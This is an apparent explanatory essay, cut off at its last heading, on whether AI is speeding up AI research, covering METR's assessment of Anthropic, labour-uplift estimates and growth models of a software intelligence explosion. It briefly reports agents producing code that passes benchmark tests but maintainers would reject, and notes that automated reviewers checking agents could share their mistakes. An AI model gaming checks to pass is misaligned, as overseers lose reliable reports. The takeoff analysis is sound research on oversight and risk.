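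Engineers and researchers could not read all of this text even if they read for all 168 hours of the week. Few of them would need to, since an agent's output includes many intermediate steps that matter only if something goes wrong. But staff must decide what to skip, because an engineer who spent 20 hours a week reading would see less than 5% of the text.

Agents spend much of their time waiting for people. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a study's finding that this waiting takes up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast Claude would make such a session only 1.25 times as fast. That limit applies to a single session, but one person can run several at once. An idle agent does the company little harm if its user is busy with another one, and Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss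 whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Managing the agents also takes time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone. Technical staff who don't manage anyone also spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago, which suggests that some of the time saved on coding goes into coordination.

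The agents have still raised output. The number of commits (submitted code changes) by software engineers rose fivefold in six months. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that they produced more after adopting new AI tools. But the company's hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on specialist technical knowledge. One would expect this shift if AI had made technical work plentiful while judgement stayed scarce.

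### Training runs take time

More researchers, human or artificial, cannot make a training run already under way finish much sooner. Chan and colleagues say the longest runs take three months or more. Suppose a lab needs three months to prepare each new model and another three to train it. Even if AI eliminated the preparation time, the lab would only double its pace, from one model every six months to one every three. If the lab already prepares one model while it trains another, the gain from faster preparation is smaller still.

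A lab can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, which is often much quicker than pretraining a new one. It can also use more efficient algorithms. A method that halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability can cut a three-month run to six weeks. But a lab that wants the strongest model its chips can produce will probably still train for three months and get a more capable model.

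Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. The delays matter most if each generation of AI researchers has to wait for a completely new model, and least if the lab can use a week's discoveries to improve its existing model.

### Which limits AI could lift

The limits on human attention look the easiest for AI to reduce. Anthropic's staff already have agents that sort other agents' requests by urgency and agents that review one another's work. People can then check the reviewing system instead of each result. This saves a lot of time if the automated reviewers are reliable, but mistakes that the reviewers share with the agents they check could go unnoticed.

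AI can also get more out of a fixed supply of experiment compute, by choosing better experiments, stopping hopeless ones sooner and making the code run faster. AI already helps to design chips, but it can't quickly produce more of them, because building factories and data centres takes years. Better models bring in money that helps a company to buy or rent more of the world's existing compute, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop. That loop depends on construction and public consent as well as on software. They say local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

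Models can produce much of their own data in mathematics and programming. But in biology and other experimental fields, checking an answer may require a laboratory test that takes several weeks, and a faster AI would still have to wait for the result.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, causing "growth spurts". Suppose a training method has two necessary parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. When that part becomes ten times as efficient, the whole method becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further work on that part can never make the whole method twice as efficient as it was originally. Progress then slows until AI or a person finds a way to improve the other part.

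## How much faster has AI progress become because of AI?

Limits on experiments, review and training time are reasons to expect the pace of progress to rise much less than labour uplift. The best evidence of how much it has risen comes from a single company. From August to October 2026, a team from METR worked inside Anthropic to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI.

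METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. It guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

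The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval does not cover all the uncertainty. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x. Estimates like this depend on which models the analyst includes and what kind of line they fit to the scores. Epoch AI compared a single straight line, a line with one bend, and several curves that steepen over time when it tested for acceleration.

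Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speedup. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make benchmark scores a poor guide to its progress. The drop is a good reason not to apply the doubling to the whole industry, though neither explanation makes 1.4x the correct estimate for Anthropic.

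### What the public scores show

Epoch AI found that the best public ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with growth speeding up in April 2024. This speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning at the leading labs. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024.

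Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code at the time, so a near-doubling in the growth of benchmark scores can happen without much help from AI. A new training method was probably enough to cause it. METR's baseline begins just before that change, so the doubling it reports comes on top of the earlier one, and the scores alone cannot show what caused the second acceleration.

A single model's score is poor evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. In Epoch AI's list of frontier models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. Scores therefore rose by about 17 points a year between the two models, and the interval for Gemini 3 Pro spans nearly five months of progress at that rate.

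One example is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted its AECI score to the public scale to compare it with OpenAI's and Google's models, and the model looked roughly on trend. Using AECI itself, Todd estimated that the same model made about six months' worth of progress in 2.2 months. Both comparisons start from the same Anthropic data. A company can make a large jump by its own standards while the industry's best score stays on trend, especially if the company started behind.

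The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He argues that results from Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Their scores continue above the old trend, and adding the latest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. The strongest evidence against a single jump therefore comes from Anthropic's own scores for models that outsiders cannot test.

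### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can therefore examine the AECI result but not most of the reasoning behind the conclusion. The 80% figure is the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted METR's grounds for it. The assessment also does not break down the acceleration by stage, such as pretraining and post-training. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

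There are reasons to trust that judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free tokens. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It also disclosed that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

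In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both descriptions were accurate, but the redaction hid how close Anthropic thought it was to a doubling, which matters because its safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

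The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates that the speedup would have to be about 10x. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps.

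The first step separates effective compute into training compute and the efficiency of the methods. It assumes that a doubled growth rate on AECI means a doubled growth rate of effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must account for all the extra growth. If methods used to account for two-thirds of the growth, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast, because 1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2. If they used to account for half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5x to 3x, and widens it to between 2x and 3x because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

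Next she estimates how much more labour it takes to find better methods that much faster. She uses a Cobb-Douglas function that weights labour and experiment compute equally, so if compute grows as it would have anyway, research output rises with the square root of labour. A lab therefore needs four to nine times the labour to get two to three times the output.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that has progressed at double speed for some months has already used up easy discoveries that would otherwise still lie ahead. Hiring grows at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10x for this reason, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

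The table's starting case assumes that AI alone has doubled the pace of progress, that methods used to supply two-thirds of progress, and that discoveries are now 30% harder than they would otherwise be. Research output then has to be 2.5 × 1.3 = 3.25 times as high, which takes 3.25² ≈ 11 times the labour. The 30% is an invented figure, chosen to bring the result close to Cotra's. Each of the other rows changes one assumption to show how sensitive the result is.

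| Assumption | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 11x |
| The pace has risen 1.4x, not 2x | 4x |
| AI causes 80% of the acceleration | 8x |
| Better methods used to supply half of progress | 15x |
| Discoveries have not become harder | 6x |
| Experiment compute is twice what the old trend implied | 5x |
| Labour has a weight of one third, not one half | 34x |
| Labour and compute are complements (σ = 0.5) | No amount is enough |

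In the last case, research output can at most double while experiment compute stays on its old path. If labour and compute are such poor substitutes, AI labour alone cannot have doubled the pace of progress.

The row with 34x is also relevant to an earlier disagreement. In Redwood Research's interpretation, Anthropic thought in the spring that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40x, while Redwood guessed 5x. An uplift of 10x would be more than enough to double Anthropic's pace if Redwood was right, but not if Anthropic was right, in which case something else must have contributed a good deal.

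A tenfold uplift is a very strong claim. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Hiring nine more people for each researcher would achieve much less, because large teams spend time on coordination and not everyone can contribute to the most important work.

### What staff report

Cotra supports her estimate with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the uplift from internal models at about 12x. The reported numbers have risen quickly. According to a forum post by wunan, an Anthropic system card (a document describing a model's test results) gave a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x among heavy users. The gap suggests that a few people reported very large gains. In spring 2026, with Mythos Preview, the figure was about 4x.

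These answers may not all refer to the same thing. Redwood Research suggested interpreting 4x strictly, to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could do all their work, including meetings, four times as fast without AI. Redwood thought an uplift of that kind very unlikely at the time. But an employee who finishes a programming task in a quarter of the usual time might honestly answer "4x" even if programming is only half the job, in which case the whole job is only 1.6 times as fast.

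METR has long been sceptical of such surveys. When METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, it objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's own research had found that people answering similar surveys often give estimates that are far from the truth.

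The agreement between 10x and 12x is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If staff overestimate their uplift by a factor of two, the true value is 6x, which fits several other rows of the table about equally well.

### What controlled trials found

The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up is a 2025 METR trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers were slower with AI but believed it had made them faster.

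That result describes early-2025 models, which could not yet work alone for hours, so it doesn't show how much AI helps researchers now. But people may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In 2025 the effect was small, and they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. They may also misjudge the size of a large effect in 2026, though a large speedup is presumably easier to notice.

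METR then ran a follow-up trial. The results, which METR discussed in February 2026, suggest that newer models do speed developers up meaningfully. But the method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others joined but held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours, and AI cuts five of them to half an hour each but doesn't change the rest. The total falls from 20 hours to 12.5, a speedup of 1.6x. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured total falls from 12 hours to 10.5, a speedup of only 1.14x. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was larger than the speedup in its raw data.

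Timing tasks has also become harder, because many developers now run agents on several at once. Each task may take as long as before, or longer, even though the developer finishes more of them in a day.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design that avoids the selection problem by giving every participant the same task and access to AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

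This pilot compares two models, so it does not measure the whole uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. The task is close to ideal for AI because a timer can score every attempt. The pilot is still the best controlled evidence that uplift rose substantially within 2026. It supports a rising trend in the staff reports but does not confirm their level. No trial in this series has measured an uplift near 10x for research as a whole.

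### More compute as a rival explanation

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic progressed faster with Mythos Preview simply by training a larger model. Leaked information described the model as part of a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. If size explains the jump, the paper notes, it might be temporary, with progress in later models slowing towards the old pace.

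METR, which saw internal compute data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Later internal models also kept scoring higher, which a single jump in model size would not easily explain.

Training compute does not include experiment compute, however, which is the subject of a stronger objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become several times as productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses Greenblatt's version of the research function, in which software progress is proportional to

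labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Suppose research output has risen to 2.5 times what the old trend implied. If the extra output came from labour alone, labour had to grow 5.3-fold. If labour and research compute grew in proportion, each had to grow only 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration drops below 50%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's exponent of 0.55 gives a similar result, 44%.

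How far this lowers AI's share depends partly on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the acceleration from those chips too. Separating labour uplift from compute still matters for predicting what happens next. Better AI can raise labour uplift again within months, whereas more research compute requires money and chips, and a company that cannot get them will lose the acceleration that comes from compute. Tadepalli also concludes that rules limiting research compute would slow progress more than you would expect from METR's 80% figure.

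METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure refers to the current acceleration. An improved training method could have started the speedup, and AI could have become its main cause later, but the evidence that would show this is not public.

### Better scores or better models?

Anthropic may also have become better at raising its benchmark scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the company might optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for others, which would inflate AECI. METR, by contrast, suggests that Anthropic tunes its models less than competitors do, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which is right. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the latest scores less certain, as saturation does for time horizons.

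Even real gains on benchmarks may not carry over to other work. AECI covers well-specified tasks, and work can pass an automatic check without being useful. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, examined code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

A constant gap of this kind would not affect the estimate of acceleration. If half of all passing work were always unusable, useful work would still speed up as much as the scores. The doubling would be overstated only if the gap had widened since October 2025, for instance because labs had put more effort into tasks that can be checked automatically. Kinniment and colleagues included open-ended tasks in METR's November tests partly for this reason, but there is no long series of such results to compare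 with AECI.

Based on the interviews, METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could. If the pace has doubled, self-improvement is still partial, because AI multiplies what Anthropic's researchers get done but they still make the main advances.

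## When would a partly automated loop start to feed on itself?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, that could be a one-time gain or the start of a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the two by what would happen if a company stopped adding staff and chips. The acceleration is self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up anyway, because each better model does enough extra research to bring the next one sooner. A software intelligence explosion requires at least this kind of acceleration. If progress would slow down instead, the loop still depends on adding people and chips.

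### A growth model with a threshold

Most of the recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe growth driven by new ideas. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is software efficiency, which doubles when a given result needs half as much computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700, or one doubling in efficiency roughly every nine months. *R* is research input. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress grows with research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress, and if it is lower, progress grows by less because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, much as recalcitrance does in Bostrom's equation.

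Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, *R*^λ · *A*^(−β). If research input stays the same, this rate falls as *A* rises. The returns to research, *r*, equal λ/β. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, the final exponent of *A*, though his threshold is also 1.)

Now suppose AI does some of the research, so that *R* is proportional to *A*^*s*. The exponent *s* is the percentage by which research input rises when efficiency rises by 1%. Under full automation *s* is 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. For any value of *s*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*s*λ − β), and it increases only if *s* × *r* is greater than 1.

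If λ = 1 and *r* = 1.2, then β is five-sixths. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes for these values if the company adds no people or chips.

| Value of *s* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI does no research) | 1.78 times as long | 181 times as long |
| 0.5 | 1.26 times as long | 8 times as long |
| 0.83 | the same | the same |
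| 1 (full automation) | 0.89 times as long | 0.35 times as long |

With *s* at 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the whole infinite series would take only about nine times as long as the first doubling. With *s* at 0.5, progress slows unless people or chips are added from outside, because each improvement brings less extra research than the next one requires. AI still contributes a great deal in that case, since the tenth doubling would take more than 20 times as long without it.

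Automating all the human work may not raise *s* to 1. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function and the compute is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research input by only 41%, so *s* is 0.5. An explosion would then require an *r* above 2. More efficient algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would raise *s*, but only if experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models.

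### Why partial automation is no guarantee

The value of *s* can change. If AI labour can fully replace human labour, *s* is AI's share of all research labour. If *r* is 1.2, AI has to supply more than five-sixths of that labour, or more than five times as much as people do, before progress feeds on itself.

Suppose people supply nine units of research effort, AI supplies one, and nobody is hired. At first, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the extra AI labour can make up for. By the time efficiency has risen 45-fold and AI supplies 45 units, progress has fallen to 23% of its original pace. It then speeds up, but efficiency must double about 14 more times before progress regains its original pace. Slowing progress in a partial loop therefore doesn't prove that the loop will never take off. A real company would hire staff and buy chips throughout, so its progress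 might never visibly slow.

Human and AI labour are not always interchangeable, since some tasks may remain beyond AI. Tadepalli shows that an explosion is possible even if AI never takes over every research task, provided that the share left to people shrinks fast enough. He uses METR's time horizons and task lengths to estimate how fast it shrinks. By his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If AI cannot do half of research work today, 20% remains for people after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three.

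His model has two conditions for an explosion:

- **Efficiency.** Each doubling of cumulative research must at least double the AI labour that a fixed set of chips can supply. Otherwise AI has to spread too little labour over a growing number of tasks.
- **Capability.** Each doubling of cumulative research must at least double the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research output. Otherwise people become the bottleneck.

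Tadepalli's central estimates satisfy both conditions, but the first only barely. Doubling research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the required 2, and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result.

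The capability estimate is less secure than an 11-fold rise suggests. Tadepalli's second condition would still hold if each doubling of the time horizon automated only 30% of the remaining work, the low end of his range, or if research needed its tasks in fixed proportions, but it would fail if both were true. METR's tasks are also mostly well specified, so as time horizons grow, work that needs research taste may be automated more slowly than programming.

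The estimate also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. For the tasks alone, it implies that the last few percent of human work need not prevent an explosion if that percentage keeps falling quickly.

### How large are the returns to research?

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If both double every year, *r* is 1, and if efficiency doubles twice a year while input doubles once, *r* is 2. This works when both have grown at steady rates.

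Computer chess gives the lowest of the published central estimates, 0.83. The estimate comes from a survey of statistical methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who summarize it in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Epoch AI). They note that frequent measurements of software progress are rare. The uncertainty range for chess, about 0.53 to 1.12, spans the threshold.

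In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that an explosion was more likely. They compared the rate of improvement in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers, and estimated the ratio to be between 1 and 4. They concluded that fully automated AI research would probably overcome diminishing returns and could produce far better systems within months, even with fixed computing power.

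Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for reinforcement learning, computer vision (1.26) and language models (1.89). Only the language-model estimate has a 90% interval entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21.

The next table shows how much these differences matter if automation is complete, λ = 1, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and there is no other bottleneck.

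| Returns to research (*r*) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | 9 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 7 weeks | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 1 week | 1.3 years |
| 3.0 | 2 days | 1 year |

The 4.5 months is an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use it to estimate how fast progress could accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and therefore an *r* of about 1.4. At that value, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would by then take five weeks.

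That calculation also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, so extra researchers would make one another more productive. Most growth models instead assume that λ is at most 1. With the same *r* and λ = 1, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months instead of 17. With *r* = 1.2, it takes about three years.

Chan and colleagues also start from today's pace, so they leave out any immediate jump when full automation arrives. They estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. Even if *r* were below 1, the jump could be large,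 but the pace would then decline from its new level.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used an *r* of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that an explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time. A commenter on the paper objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. The criticism is fair, since a simulation can show what follows from a range of guesses without making them more accurate.

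### Why the data settle so little

No company has published a long record of its research input and the efficiency it gained, so Ho and Whitfill had to count the people who published papers in each field. Their estimate of *r* would be wrong if they left out a neighbouring field that contributed ideas and grew at a different rate.

The estimates of efficiency growth vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input (people and experiment compute combined) has been tripling every year. If efficiency also triples every year, as one estimate for pretraining suggests, *r* is 1. If it rises 2.5-fold, *r* is 0.83, and if it rises tenfold, the highest figure they cite for all of model development, *r* is 2.1. The published range therefore includes both a loop that fades and one that explodes.

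Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about efficiency growth matters more than everything else in his model combined. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest. His estimate of *r*, 1.07, is for the efficiency of running models, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Most other estimates use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

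Estimates of *r* are also biased in both directions. Companies had more computing power every year while they made these software improvements, and some of the improvements work only in large training runs. With a fixed supply of chips, *r* would probably be lower than estimates from past data. But most estimates leave out post-training and the software around a model, which have improved a lot. They also treat a better model as equivalent to more copies of an older one. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, as Chan and colleagues suggest may be true, a gain in ability could be worth more than these estimates assume.

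### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues take a more direct approach that doesn't require full automation, asking how much extra research each improvement in AI has produced so far. By their estimates, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, research effort has to double over those 4.5 points, or grow by about 15% per point, for the loop to sustain itself.

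Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefits of AI for engineering were still uncertain. Anthropic's staff later reported an uplift of about 4x from Mythos Preview. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% a point. That is below the threshold, which would have required about a twelvefold rise, and it corresponds to an *s* × *r* of about 0.56 in the growth model.

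This result is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that *r* is 1. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, *s* × *r* would be 1.06, just above the threshold. But a fourfold labour uplift raises research effort by less than fourfold. If labour has half the weight, research effort only doubled, and *s* × *r* would be 0.53 even with an *r* of 1.89. Cunningham and colleagues also think 4x is very likely an overestimate.

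The average may also hide a recent rise. Suppose the uplift reached only 1.3x over the first ten points and then climbed to 4x over the last six. Research effort would have grown by about 20% per point over those six points, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The later reports of a 12x uplift also suggest a recent rise. But if labour has half the weight, even a 12x uplift means only 3.5 times the research effort, or growth of about 8% per point over the same 16 points.

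The loop gets stronger mainly when the next model can find improvements that the last one missed. More copies of today's agents would not necessarily help much. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and its returns fell much more slowly. In a case like this, running more agents on the same chips adds little research.

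Revenue pays for more chips and data, and this feedback adds to the strength of the software loop. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loops through chips and data add 0.5, the total is 1.1, and progress can accelerate even though neither part could sustain it alone. This acceleration would be slower than a software explosion because factories and data centres take time to build.

Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. The papers differ mainly in emphasis. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation and find the evidence for an explosion strong enough to act on. Cunningham and colleagues measure the current loop and find it too weak for now. Both can be right, because *s* would be much higher under full automation than it is today.

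Ord has a more basic objection to both approaches, which is that a value above or below the threshold describes only the period of progress that produced the data. Researchers can extrapolate from it if efficiency follows the same power law at every level, but nobody knows whether it does. Later growth could be strong enough to make up for weak growth now, or weak enough to offset strong growth now. Ord therefore treats such measurements as limited evidence, and also wants to know how the returns are changing and how short each cycle of the loop can become.

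### The time it takes to train a successor

The growth equation assumes that every small improvement immediately helps find the next one. In practice, a lab may have to wait months for a new model. Ord calls the length of one cycle of the loop the "generation time" and shows that it changes the mathematics.

Suppose efficiency, *A*, starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², with time measured in units of three months. It then becomes infinite after three months. If the gains instead arrive only with a new model every three months, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over a year. This growth is explosive by any ordinary standard, but *A* always remains finite. Ord proves that *A* can become infinite only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is very unlikely in practice.

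A minimum generation time would therefore rule out the mathematical singularity, but not a fast takeoff. The speed of progress would depend on how much each generation improved on the last. If every generation took three months and doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year. Ord finds a similar path plausible, in which growth starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the loop, and then settles at a much faster but steady rate until it approaches a limit. He warns that even a constant tenfold speedup, which would produce a decade of progress each year, could be dangerous.

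Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms could keep shortening training runs. A lab would have to divide each gain between a shorter run and a stronger model. For example, a 64-fold gain in efficiency could cut a three-month run to about 11 days and still give the new model eight times the effective compute. This could keep shortening the loop, but each new model would improve less than if the lab had kept the run at three months.

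Labs can also improve parts of the system without a new training run. An agent can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) in seconds. Ord doubts that this would lead to much improvement without changes to the model, because such quick loops cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. The slower loops matter most, and they take anywhere from months for a better pretraining method to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines.

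### Running out of improvements

Any explosion would also have to end, because *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, as Chan and colleagues note. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 shows that there was plenty of room for improvement in 2019, but not how much is left.

The remaining room for efficiency gains matters most when *r* is only slightly above 1. With λ = 1 and *r* = 3, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would increase the pace of progress 100-fold. With *r* = 1.2, the same gain would increase it only about 3.2-fold, and a tenfold increase would require about a millionfold gain. A loop can therefore pass the threshold of *r* = 1 without producing a fast takeoff.

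Progress may hit a ceiling below the limits of physics. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network might be much less intelligent than some other design running on the same chips, and that the best silicon chip might be far worse than the best possible computer. Training data could also run short in fields where much of the knowledge has never been written down. A breakthrough might remove such a ceiling, but the loop would have to produce it while still limited by that ceiling.

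Efficiency could also keep rising without making AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. Progress could then accelerate sharply on tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as programming and mathematics, but be much slower on messier work. Ord argues similarly that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests. It might still be unable to learn a new job from a few examples, as a person can.

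## Which development tasks could be automated by 2030?

Most forecasts of automated AI research extend the trend in some measured quantity until it reaches a chosen milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses two main milestones for research. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would rather keep on its own than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In the group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a SAR to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

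### From a trend to a date

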